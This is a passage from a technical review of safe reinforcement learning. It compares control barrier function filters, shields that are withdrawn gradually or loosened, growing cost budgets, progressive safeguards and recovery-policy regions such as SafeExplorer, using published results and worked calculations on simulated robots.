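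At the ledge, with $h$ = 0.5 m and $\alpha$ = 1 per second, the filter allows the robot to approach the edge at up to 0.5 m/s. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, a proposal of 1 m/s scores −0.5 on the first part and −0.63 on the second, for a total of −1.13. A proposal of 0.6 m/s scores −0.14, and any proposal of 0.5 m/s or less scores zero. This is the kind of graded penalty that Markgraf and colleagues favour. It is also heavy, since Yang and colleagues multiplied it by 100 in their navigation task, where an actual collision carried a penalty of 1.

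In that task, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, all in random positions. Yang and colleagues trained policies with both the filter and the safety reward, with each one alone, and with neither, then tested each policy in 1,000 new environments. The policy trained with both succeeded in 99.0% of tests with the filter on and 92.7% with it removed. For the policy trained with the filter alone, removing the filter lowered the success rate from 98.8% to 38.7%, below the 51.4% of the policy trained with neither. This is strong evidence that the policy had come to depend on the filter, and it agrees with the ledge example and with Könighofer and colleagues' result for shields without a penalty.

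The policy trained with the safety reward and no filter succeeded in 91.9% of tests, 0.8 percentage points less than the policy trained with the filter. Over 1,000 tests, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so almost all of the robot's safety without the filter seems to have come from the reward. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the difference grew to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%), which suggests that filtered training may make a policy more robust. The filter had clearer benefits during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

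A safety reward does not always work so well without a supervisor. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learner decides what control to apply and how long to wait before the next decision. Its reward included a term based on a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its resting state. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the policy visited a much wider range of states and received less reward at each step. They concluded that the reward could not replace the supervisor, and their design keeps the supervisor active at deployment.

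In Yang and colleagues' tests on the Unitree G1 humanoid, the robot used a depth camera to avoid cylindrical obstacles, even when its velocity command pointed straight at one. It climbed stairs without a camera view of them, by sensing its own joints and movement, and managed 30 cm steps on which a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled. These tests show that a policy can behave safely on hardware without the filter, but they provide little evidence of why. The comparison policy lacked both the filter and the safety reward, and for the stairs the researchers had also changed the rewards for foot clearance and contact force. They describe individual runs and give no failure rates.

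### Why the two results may differ

Yang and colleagues' results disagree with the snake experiments less than they seem to. In the snake experiments, Könighofer and colleagues found that shielded training did clearly worse than unshielded training with a penalty of 100 for each collision. The nearest equivalent to that unshielded training in Yang and colleagues' study is the policy trained with the safety reward alone, and filtered training roughly tied with it. Neither study found that training with a supervisor produced a clearly safer policy for undisturbed conditions than training with an adequate penalty and no supervisor.

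One likely reason is that the danger was easier to learn in the navigation task. The safety condition there depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle and the speed of approach, and the penalty changes smoothly with both. In the game, the penalty jumps from 0 to 100 at a threshold of risk that depends on another player's future moves. Small errors also matter less in navigation. A robot that approaches an obstacle slightly too fast has broken the filter's condition but has not yet hit anything and can slow down at the next step, whereas a snake that enters the wrong corridor cannot change course until the next crossing.

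Yang and colleagues also had far more data, about 6 million steps (4,096 parallel simulations of 1,500 steps each) compared with 270,000 for the snake. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

### Whether a good signal makes gradual withdrawal unnecessary

Gradual withdrawal can itself supply the signal that is missing at the ledge. Suppose there is no penalty, but the shield fails to act on a random tenth of occasions, and a fall leaves the robot 50 points worse off than a safe step. Proposing the unsafe step then costs the robot 5 points on average, and it becomes as careful as a robot with a penalty of 5. But it learns this from real falls. At the start, while it still proposes the unsafe step half the time, about 14% of episodes would end in one. A penalty has the same effect with no falls at all, so a designer who only needs the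 learner to tell safe proposals from unsafe ones has no reason to withdraw the shield gradually. (A cap on the number of rescues is another way to make relying on them costly.)

A penalty cannot give the learner practice in places the supervisor keeps it out of. It also cannot correct a supervisor that blocks safe actions, because the learner never sees their results. Withdrawing the supervisor in stages could help with both problems, since each stage lets the learner try a few more actions and see the results while the supervisor still prevents the worst actions.

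Even with a good signal, removing the CBF-RL filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% of tests. Dropping the filter all at once is simple, and the extra failures may be acceptable in a simulator, but they would not be on a machine that a single collision could destroy. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Könighofer and colleagues compared abrupt with gradual removal under the same penalty, so their results cannot show whether gradual removal would have prevented some of those failures.

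## Making a shield act less often or less strictly

A designer can weaken a shield by switching it off increasingly often, or by leaving it on and raising the risk it tolerates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested the first method against removing the shield all at once. Gradual removal did far better in their experiments, though it is unclear how much of the difference came from the gradual schedule.

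### Six grid tasks with a fading shield

The tasks take place on small grids where the learner has incomplete information. In Obstacle, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. In Refuel, a rover crosses the grid with noisy readings of its position and battery. In Avoid and Evade, the learner must reach a goal without being caught by other robots. In Intercept, it must catch another robot before that robot leaves through one of two exits. In Rocks, it must deliver a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one.

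The learner can't observe its exact state, so the shield works with the set of states the learner could be in. A *state estimator* updates this set after every action and observation, using a model that lists which moves are possible but not how likely they are. The shield permits an action only if, whatever the learner observes next, the learner could still avoid every forbidden state and reach the goal with probability 1. This is a pre-shield, so it removes the other actions before the learner chooses. On Obstacle, a random policy crashes after about 12 steps without the shield, but with it the policy cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps.

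Carr and colleagues trained each learner for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. In two of the four conditions, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. They then either switched it off or applied it with a probability $p$ that fell from 1 to 0. An episode could contain at most one violation, and the counts below are averages over the six tasks.

| Condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
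|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent shield | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The shield prevented every violation in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations under sudden removal occurred in the remaining 4,000, a rate of 47%, compared with 63% for the learner that never had a shield. The shielded episodes taught the learner something about the task but little about safety, as one would expect from a mask. Carr and colleagues likewise say that a learner relies too much on a shield that disappears suddenly.

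Rewards followed a similar pattern. The learner still earned more after sudden removal of its shield than the learner that never had one, and after gradual removal it earned about as much as the learner with a permanent shield.

### How many violations a fade should cause

A violation can happen only when the shield is off. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the shield is on in episode $k$, and let $u_k$ be the learner's own *unsafe rate*, the probability that it would commit a violation in that episode if it acted alone. The expected number of violations is then

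$$\mathbb{E}[\text{violations}] = \sum_k (1 - p_k)\, u_k$$

Few violations during a fade can therefore mean either that the learner has become safe or that $p$ stayed high while the learner was still dangerous, and the total alone doesn't show which.

Suppose $p$ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the 4,000 episodes after the first 1,000. The shield is then off half the time on average during those 4,000 episodes, so the learner faces the equivalent of 2,000 unshielded episodes. The table estimates the resulting unsafe count for a learner that never improved, using unsafe rates from the other conditions. The two post-training rates are calculated on the assumption that their counts also cover 5,000 episodes.

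| Source of the unsafe rate | Unsafe rate | Expected violations in a linear fade |
|---|---|---|
| Training with no shield | 63% | 1,261 |
| Training after sudden removal | 47% | 933 |
| After training with no shield | 20% | 409 |
| After training with sudden removal | 10% | 201 |

The second row is probably the best guide to how the learner would have behaved when the fade began. It predicts 933 violations, about 35 times the 27 that Carr and colleagues counted. If their fade was linear, the learner's unsafe rate must have averaged about 1.35% over the episodes without the shield. If the rate had stayed at 47%, the shield would have had to be on in 98.5% of episodes to keep the total to 27.

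The decay rate would help to decide between these explanations, but Carr and colleagues do not report it. They write only that they reduced $p$ "by learning rate $\alpha$", without giving a value for $\alpha$ or saying how often they applied it. The appendix lists a learning rate of 0.03 for the optimiser, which updates the policy network, but nothing connects that number to the shield. If they had subtracted 0.03 from $p$ after every episode, the shield would have disappeared within 34 episodes, and gradual removal would have been almost the same as sudden removal. If they had subtracted it at every evaluation, once every 100 episodes, the fade would have lasted about 3,400 episodes.

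The count after training is better evidence that the learner had become safe. If the shield was off by then, as a fade to 0 implies, the learner alone committed 5 violations in 5,000 episodes, an unsafe rate of 0.1%. A high $p$ could have kept the count low during training even if the learner had never improved, but it could not explain a low count with the shield off.

The formula also assumes that a random draw decides at the start of each episode whether the shield is on. A separate draw at every step is more dangerous for the same $p$. For the ledge robot at the start of training, a shield that failed at random a tenth of the time let about 14% of episodes end in a fall, compared with the 8.75% that would if the shield were off for a tenth of whole episodes. Carr and colleagues do not specify which method they used.

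### Why gradual removal may have done better

Learning from mistakes does not explain the size of the difference between the fade and sudden removal, even if the fade introduced danger slowly enough for such learning. Suppose that every violation cuts the learner's unsafe rate by a fifth. Getting from 47% to 0.1% would then take about 28 violations, close to the 27 in the experiment. It would also take about 28 after sudden removal, though over fewer episodes. If the learner learned only from violations, and equally from each, the schedule would affect when they happened but hardly affect how many there were.

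Something else must have made sudden removal so harmful. During a fade, the learner still completes many episodes safely, and these strengthen the behaviour that reaches the goal. After sudden removal, a run of crashes may replace them. Several of the tasks give a reward of −1,000 for a violation, and a learning rate of 0.03 is high for a neural network, so a few bad episodes in a row could have overwritten much of what the policy had learned. Repeating the sudden removal with smaller updates could test this guess.

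A penalty may also have contributed. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, describes a gradual transition in which the learner receives an immediate negative reward whenever it takes an action the shield would have blocked, and this penalty shrinks over time. The published version says only that applying the shield with probability $p$ allows negative rewards for such actions, which could simply mean the ordinary negative reward for a crash. If the experiments included an extra penalty, the learner had a direct safety signal under gradual removal but not under sudden removal, so the comparison would partly measure the effect of the penalty. The CBF-RL results show how large that effect can be.

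Carr and colleagues also withdrew only the shield. In the runs they plot, the learner used the state estimator's output as its input throughout, and they note that a policy trained this way cannot run without it. The estimator supplies safety-relevant information, although it doesn't block any actions. In one Obstacle example, the learner might have been in any of several squares, and a move south would have hit a trap from some of them. It still valued that move at 784, more than any other move. When the estimator narrowed the possibilities to the squares near the trap, the value fell to −456. A robot that had to give up both the shield and the estimator might behave much worse than these results suggest.

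Carr and colleagues report violation counts only for REINFORCE, though they also plot a deep Q-network's rewards when its shield is removed. They average the counts over six tasks without breaking them down, so an average of 27 could mean 162 violations in one task and none in the others. In Evade, the shield often blocks nothing, and many of the actions it does block would rarely have led to a collision, so removing it there is weak evidence about more dangerous settings. Even so, gradual removal had about 70 times fewer violations during training and 100 times fewer afterwards, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

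### Raising the risk a shield tolerates

A shield that is sometimes off permits every action while it is off. A *probabilistic shield*, like the one in the snake game, gives the designer finer control by blocking actions whose lowest achievable risk is above a threshold. Because the shield stores these risks in a table before training, the designer can change the threshold at any time without recalculating them.

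Papers define the threshold, usually written $\delta$, in opposite directions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, $\delta$ is the highest risk allowed, so raising it makes the shield more permissive:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta$$

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available, and raising $\delta$ makes the shield stricter:

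$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a')$$

Suppose the safest action has a 2% risk of a violation and a shortcut has an 8% risk. The first rule permits the shortcut when $\delta$ is at least 0.08, and the second permits it when $\delta$ is at most 0.25. Under the second rule, $\delta = 1$ allows only the safest actions, and $\delta = 0$ allows every action.

Under the second rule, a gradual schedule can remove the shield suddenly in some states. If the safest action has no risk at all, the right-hand side of the rule is zero, and the shield blocks every risky action for any $\delta$ above zero. Lowering $\delta$ from 1 to 0.01 then changes nothing, and the last step to 0 permits everything at once, including actions that are certain to cause a violation. The first rule avoids this problem because it admits actions one by one in order of risk. However, in states where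 every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky actions, so loosening the threshold has no effect until it reaches their risk.

With a threshold of 5%, more than 5% of episodes can end in a violation. The calculation assumes safe behaviour after the action, but the learner may take another 5% risk at the next step. Twenty independent risks of 5% add up to a 64% chance of at least one violation. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely even though the shield permitted each of them. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits the total by adding the learner's remaining risk budget to its state and using a learned estimate of future risk to shield its policy.

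Most experiments with probabilistic shields keep the threshold fixed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, compares thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a slippery path beside lava, but each learner trained with only one of them. Both thresholds kept violations low and led to high rewards early in training.

Jansen and colleagues change the threshold $\delta$ during a run, using a method they call *iterative weakening*. When the learner's performance stops improving, they lower $\delta$ slightly, which permits more actions. As soon as it makes progress again, they restore the old value. This helps the learner past an obstacle the shield has created, but it does not withdraw the shield, which returns to full strength each time. They tested the method in the arcade game Pac-Man with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learner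 won 84% of its 300 training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest, with four ghosts, it won none either way, though the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The shielded results combine the effects of shielding and weakening, and they were measured during training, with the shield on.

A shield's strictness can also depend on the situation rather than the stage of training. In Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a second learner adjusts at every step how strongly a navigation shield avoids obstacles and how closely the shield follows the first learner's proposals. In simulation, robots with this shield reached more goals than robots with conventional shields and had fewer collisions than robots trained with constraints alone. The method could make a permanent shield less restrictive,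 but it has no rule that reduces the shield's influence as the first learner improves.

### Safety budgets that grow during training

Schedules for changing strictness are better developed in constrained reinforcement learning, where a limit on total cost takes the place of a shield. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes Simmer, a method that starts training with a smaller cost limit than the task requires and then raises it to the real one.

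The learner sees its remaining budget as part of its state. If $d$ is the budget for the episode and $l_t$ is the cost at step $t$, the remaining budget $z_t$ follows

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}$$

where $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for costs. With no discounting, $z_t$ is simply the budget minus the costs so far. This information matters when two routes through a hazardous area cross. A robot that has already spent a long time in the hazard must take the shorter way out, while a robot that has spent little can take either, and without $z_t$ the two would be in the same state.

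This scheme protects the learner by setting a budget below the final limit, which leaves a margin for error without blocking any actions. Suppose the final limit is 25 and an early policy exceeds its budget by 10. With a budget of 10, the cost reaches 20 and stays within the limit. With a budget of 25, it reaches 35 and violates the limit. Sootla and colleagues observed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost.

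They propose two ways to adjust the budget after each round of training. The first uses a *PI controller*, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the latest error and to the sum of recent errors. The designer sets a schedule of reference budgets, and the error $e_k$ is the reference minus the cost the learner actually incurred:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \text{clip}\Big(K_p e_k + K_i \sum_i e_i,\; -\Delta,\; \Delta\Big)$$

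The clip keeps each change between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. One experiment used $K_p = 0.01$ and $K_i = 0.005$. With these values, a learner that exceeded its reference by 10 for the first time would have its budget cut by 0.15, provided $\Delta$ was at least 0.15. The full version also smooths the error and limits how much past error accumulates.

The second method uses Q-learning to choose whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. If the learner has gone well over its budget, lowering the budget earns a reward of 2 and the other choices earn −1. If the learner has stayed well under its budget, raising it earns 2, keeping it earns 1 and lowering it earns −1. This method needs less planning because it finds the switching points itself, though the designer must still list the possible budgets.

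On a task where the learner swings a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of angles, fewer episodes broke the limit with either method than with the same algorithm on a fixed budget. The PI controller did better, helped by its planned schedule. Neither method prevented an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues regard as unavoidable without more prior knowledge. On harder robot tasks, they used a simple schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Returns were about the same as with a fixed budget, and costs during training were generally lower. The learner needed more data because it had to learn a series of policies.

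These results support starting strict, but they provide little evidence about removing a supervisor, because the learner remains subject to the final budget, which is the limit the designer wanted all along. Sootla and colleagues found scheduling largely redundant on simple tasks with a limit on average cost, because adding the remaining budget to the state was enough. They also assume that the learner can solve the task under every budget on the list. If a budget is too strict, the learner might learn only to stay away from the goal.

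### Safety rules that gain exceptions

*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the definition of a violation. Its *safeguard* is a small state machine that tracks what the learner has encountered and done. If the learner breaks the current rule, the safeguard replaces the learner's ordinary reward with a penalty. The safeguard isn't a shield because it doesn't block or replace actions, so the learner can enter lava from the first episode.

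In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, the first rules forbid the learner from ever touching lava or approaching a monster called a creeper. A later rule permits contact with lava once the learner has taken wood to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. Another permits contact with the creeper once the learner has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could make a sword. Without these preparations, the penalty still applies. Training therefore moves from simple rules that are too strict to accurate ones.

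When the safeguard enters a new state, such as "has taken wood to the workbench", the learner reuses what it learned in earlier states. In the simplest version, it begins with a weighted average of the action values from those states, so it still tends to avoid lava and has to discover that lava is now safe. Over ten runs, Omi and colleagues found that this progressive method had fewer violations and a higher return than training under the final, most complicated rule from the start. In a second experiment, in the shooter game Doom, it matched the return of ordinary reinforcement learning and had the fewest violations of the methods they tested.

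Their language-model experiment relaxes the safeguard even less. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to correct queries that search code for security vulnerabilities. The safeguard graded the model's outputs by how accurately they detected vulnerabilities, starting with a simple instruction and moving to more complicated ones. The model earned more reward this way than when it trained only on the final instruction, which produced no meaningful reward. No supervisor intervened in its outputs, and the published result is a reward curve with no count of safety violations. The experiment is evidence that ordering instructions from easy to hard can help a language model learn, but it does not test whether a model stays safe as its protection loosens.

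### Starting with relaxed constraints

A curriculum can also move from relaxed constraints to strict ones, as the CLiC curriculum in a method called RECRL does. When the constraint is a shield, the exposure formula shows how this order can lead to more violations. Suppose a learner's unsafe rate is 40% for its first 1,000 episodes and 4% for the next 1,000. If the shield is off in 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, the expected number of violations is 40 + 20 = 60. If it is off in 50% of the first group and 10% of the second, the expected number is 200 + 4 = 204, because the shield is off more often while the learner is more dangerous. The calculation assumes that the learner improves equally fast in both cases, which may overstate the violations from a relaxed start, since early mistakes could speed up learning.

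The relaxed start makes more sense when strict constraints would stop the learner from ever discovering how to do the task, as can happen in Carr and colleagues' Refuel task. The shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever it might run out of fuel, and the rover may need several attempts before it happens to get far enough to reach the goal. When episodes lasted only 13 steps, the shielded learner never reached the goal, while an unshielded learner often did by risking an empty battery. In a simulator, a designer could let the rover take that risk first and impose the fuel constraint later. On a real rover, it would be better to lengthen the episodes, which also solved the problem in the experiment.

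The two orders lead to different results. A learner whose constraints tighten finishes training under the strictest constraint, so it is not gradually prepared to act without a supervisor. Its final policy may still be safe without one, but the curriculum alone is no reason to expect that.

### Matching the method to the hazard

Switching a shield off at random exposes the learner to the worst outcomes as well as the mild ones. The first time the shield is off, a robot on the platform can stumble or walk off the ledge. If each fall destroyed a robot, the 27 violations in Carr and colleagues' best fade would mean 27 lost robots. Carr and colleagues recommend disabling a shield mainly when it is too conservative, for instance when some of the states it forbids are unfortunate but not critical to safety. For hazards like these, switching the shield off at random has an advantage over a penalty,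 because the learner can discover that some of the blocked actions were safe.

Gradually raising a risk threshold keeps the actions most likely to cause a violation blocked until late in the schedule, but it doesn't account for how serious the violation would be. A single threshold of 5% would permit an action with a 4% chance of a fall that destroys the robot and block one with a 10% chance of scuffing its foot. To account for severity, a designer needs a separate threshold for each hazard, so that the shield can allow more scuffs while its limit on falls stays fixed.

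Cost budgets can represent severity directly, since the designer can assign a much higher cost to a fall than to a scuff. Whether this protects the robot depends on whether the limit applies to each episode or to the average. If every episode must stay within a budget of 25, a fall with a cost of 1,000 is never acceptable. If only the average must stay within 25, the learner may fall once every 40 episodes. Rules with exceptions suit hazards that become safe under conditions a sensor can detect, such as lava with a bridge across it.

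Loosening a threshold also makes the final removal of the shield difficult. A learner trained up to a 5% threshold has had no practice with riskier actions, and removing the shield makes them all available at once. A penalty would make the learner less likely to choose them, but where a single fall is unacceptable, it is safer to loosen the shield for minor hazards and keep it permanently for serious ones.

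## Enlarging the region in which the learner acts alone

A designer can gradually withdraw a recovery policy by enlarging the region in which the learner acts alone. SafeExplorer (Daneshmand et al., July 2026) starts with a small safe region around the robot's normal posture and enlarges it throughout training, so the learner handles increasingly large deviations by itself. In simulations, learners trained this way fell far less often than learners that never had a recovery policy. By the end, some could manage without the recovery policy, but others still depended on it.

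### How the region grows

Training consists of $N$ updates, each of which collects 8,192 steps of experience and then adjusts the policy. At update $u$, the radius of the safe region is

$$d(u) = d_0 + \frac{u-1}{N}\, d_{\max}$$

For the four-legged Ant, $d_0 = 0.01$, $d_{\max} = 0.4$ and $N = 976$. The radius limits a distance that is almost entirely the error in the torso's height, in metres, because the formula gives tilt very little weight. At first, the recovery policy therefore takes over when the torso is 1 cm above or below its normal height of 75 cm. This margin grows to 21 cm halfway through training and 41 cm at the end. By the end, the recovery policy takes over when the torso drops to 34 cm, just before the Ant counts as fallen at 30 cm.

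The recovery policy is a neural network that Daneshmand and colleagues trained beforehand to stand up from random postures. Its weights stay fixed while the learner trains, and it always picks the same action in the same state.

### Learning from steps the learner did not choose

Suppose the ledge robot crosses the line and the recovery policy takes ten steps to bring it back. If the algorithm records those ten actions as the learner's own, the policy gradient will be wrong. Say the learner would choose the recovery policy's action in a given state only 1% of the time. If the learner acted alone, its actions on the other 99% of visits would balance that action's effect on the update. But the recovery policy takes the action on every visit, so the mixed data contains no other actions to balance it.

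Daneshmand and colleagues remove this bias by leaving the recovery steps out of the gradient. Their proof starts from the probability of a whole episode $\tau$, which is a product of four factors:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1) \prod_{t:\, s_t \in R} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t:\, s_t \notin R} \pi_{\text{rec}}(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $R$ is the safe region, $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery policy, and $P$ describes how the robot moves. Only the learner's own choices depend on its parameters $\theta$, so the other factors vanish when one differentiates the logarithm. The gradient of the mixed policy's expected return is therefore

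$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\, s_t \in R} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G\Big]$$

The return $G$ still covers the whole episode, so if the learner leaves the region, the takeover that follows affects its return. The proof requires the takeover to depend only on the state, so it doesn't cover a post-shield, which reacts to the action the learner proposes.

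*Importance sampling*, the usual correction for data from another policy, weights each step by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. That ratio doesn't exist when the recovery policy is deterministic and the actions are continuous. Daneshmand and colleagues also tried a randomised recovery policy, for which the ratio does exist. Even with capped weights, importance sampling earned 40% less reward than masking on Ant and 7% less on Go1, a simulated four-legged Unitree robot. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, the two methods earned about the same reward.

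Training collapsed when the researchers removed the mask from two versions of their method. PPO divides each action's probability after an update by its probability before, and the learner gave the recovery actions such tiny probabilities that these ratios became enormous. On HalfCheetah, nine of ten runs of one version ended with a negative return. On Go1, the two versions had 82 and 164 times as many falls as they did with the mask.

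An older rule, from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), avoids this problem by treating the recovery policy as part of the environment and crediting the outcome to the action the learner proposed. Daneshmand and colleagues accept this for off-policy learning but say that it biases an on-policy update. That is doubtful for their own scheme, because outside the region the recovery policy acts whatever the learner proposes. The proposal therefore has no effect on what follows, and its contributions to the policy gradient average out to zero. These contributions do add noise, which is a good enough reason to mask them.

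### Imitating recoveries that worked

Masking has a drawback for a learner that will one day act alone. It gets no policy gradient from states outside the region, yet every enlargement of the region makes it responsible for some of them. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that raises the probability of the recovery policy's actions in those states:

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{rec}}} \sum_{t:\, s_t \notin R} \sigma_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{rec}} \mid s_t)$$

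$N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of recovery steps in the batch, and $\lambda$ is a weight, normally 0.001. The switch $\sigma_t$ is 1 if the takeover brought the robot back into the region and 0 if it ended in a fall. Takeovers on Ant lasted 159 steps on average, so without the switch a single failed takeover could give the learner well over a hundred examples of actions that led to a fall.

They also changed how the algorithm values a takeover. Recovery steps earn no reward in the training signal, so a successful takeover of $k$ steps is worth $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state in which the learner resumes. The algorithm uses this figure directly instead of having the critic estimate it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a takeover of 159 steps leaves only 20% of that value. This works much like a penalty for needing rescue that increases with the length of the takeover.

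Results on Ant show which of these changes mattered. The counts are averages over ten runs, except for masking alone, which had five.

| Version | Reward | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 222 | 50,011 |
| Masking and direct values | 460 | 30,321 |
| Imitation without masking | 395 | 24,584 |
| Masking and imitation | 2,866 | 662 |
| All three (SafeExplorer) | 2,698 | 866 |

Masking and imitation worked only together, and the direct values made no clear difference on the Ant robot. Removing the bias alone did not teach the Ant to stay up.

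Daneshmand and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to the switch that excludes failed recoveries. Their reasoning is sensible, but none of their versions imitates every recovery, so the comparison shows the benefit of imitation more clearly than the benefit of the switch. A softer version, which weighted each recovery by how much it improved the robot's estimated prospects, reached a reward of only 663 on Ant. Too much imitation also lowered Ant's reward, to about 1,000 with $\lambda = 1$, presumably because the learner was copying a controller that can only stand.

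Imitation also addresses a conflict at the edge of such regions, which Wang, Yuan and Ren described in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). If an obstacle lies between a robot and its target, the learner drives the robot towards the target, the recovery policy drives it away, and the robot moves back and forth. This sometimes continued after both policies had finished training. To fix this, they gave the learner an extra reward for matching the recovery policy's action in risky states, whether or not the recovery worked.

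### A bound on what the learner loses without support

The masked gradient improves $J_{\text{mix}}$, the return with the recovery policy on. For withdrawal, the important quantity is $J$, the return of the learner alone. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference using $\beta$, the share of time that the learner would spend outside the region if nobody intervened. (Later steps count for less in this share, as they do in the return.)

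The argument uses a standard result called the performance difference lemma. It says that $J - J_{\text{mix}}$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average *advantage* of the learner's actions, meaning how much more return they bring than the mixed policy would get from the same state. Inside the region the two policies are identical, so the average advantage is zero. Outside it, the advantage has a limit. If every reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, every return lies between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so two returns differ by at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The learner is outside for a share $\beta$ of the time, which gives

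$$|J - J_{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\, r_{\max}\, \beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is $20{,}000\, r_{\max}\, \beta$. Two returns can differ by at most $200\, r_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $\beta$ is below 1%. The bound on the loss is a tenth of this maximum difference at $\beta = 0.1\%$ and five times the maximum at $\beta = 5\%$.

To guarantee that $\beta$ stays below 1%, the learner's chance of leaving the region at each step must be no more than about 1 in 10,000, or one exit in ten full episodes. The limit is this low because, in the worst case, a learner that leaves never comes back, and $\beta$ can then be as high as 99 times that chance.

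Nobody can observe $\beta$ during training either, because the recovery policy takes over as soon as the learner leaves the region. The training data show the share of steps on which the recovery policy acts, which can be very different from $\beta$. If a robot leaves the region once in 1,000 steps and the recovery policy returns it in five, the recovery policy acts on 0.5% of steps, but without it the robot might have stayed outside for hundreds. Measuring $\beta$ requires running the learner without the recovery policy, and that test already gives the loss of return directly.

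The bound also covers only return, not falls. In practice, designers can use it to identify what they should try to reduce, and a larger region reduces $\beta$ because it leaves less space outside.

### Falls in training on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues trained ten learners on each robot, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1. They measured the rewards below with the recovery policy active.

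| Robot | SafeExplorer's reward | SafeExplorer's falls | Unsupervised PPO's falls | Falls in pretraining the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,855 | 15 | 3,899 | 168 |
| Ant | 2,698 | 866 | 37,600 | 17,723 |
| Go1 | 5,509 | 830 | 17,458 | 5,469 |

During the main training, SafeExplorer cut falls by factors of about 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on Go1. These figures leave out the falls that occurred while the recovery policy was being pretrained. If all of those falls are counted against a single training run, the reductions shrink to factors of 21, 2 and 2.8. If 40 runs share one recovery policy, Daneshmand and colleagues calculate factors of 200, 29 and 18. Pretraining could also take place in a simulator or a padded rig, where falls do little harm.

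Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of falls and uses no recovery policy, did as well on safety in two of the three tasks, with 17 falls on HalfCheetah and 838 on Ant. It needed no pretraining, but its reward on Ant was less than half of SafeExplorer's. On Go1, it had more than twice as many falls as PPO.

Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL by moving only its rule for recording actions into PPO, so that the methods they compared would differ mainly in how they handled recovery steps. This version fell about 52,000 times on Ant, more than PPO with no recovery policy. The result isn't evidence against the original Recovery RL, which uses off-policy learning and a learned trigger.

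### The learners with recovery switched off

On Ant, the learners did well alone. In a test with the recovery policy switched off, they earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times. Learners trained with unsupervised PPO earned 299 and fell 939 times, and the adapted Recovery RL learners earned 83 and fell 972 times.

These Ant learners had trained with a wider final region than those in the table ($d_{\max} = 0.56$), which makes the result more relevant to withdrawal. A collapsing Ant reaches the fall height at a distance of about 0.45, and the radius passed that value with about a fifth of training left. After that, the recovery policy could no longer catch a collapse, so the learners were in effect practising without it.

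The fall counts are harder to interpret. Daneshmand and colleagues say they tested the final policy but don't say for how many episodes. The worst learners fell 974 times on Ant and 1,951 times on Go1, almost exactly the number of training updates on each robot (976 and 1,953). The counts therefore look like totals from one test episode per update. If so, some of the 90 falls came from partly trained policies.

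A separate set of runs used the main radii and gives clearer figures for the end of training.

| Robot | Return with recovery | Return without recovery | Steps under recovery | Falls per episode without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 4.8% | 0.39 |

HalfCheetah's final region contains every posture short of a fall, so its recovery policy would have been idle at the end however badly the learner ran. The evidence that the learner was safe comes from the last column, which shows that it never fell. Ant's return was the same with and without recovery, but the learner still fell in 12% of episodes when acting alone.

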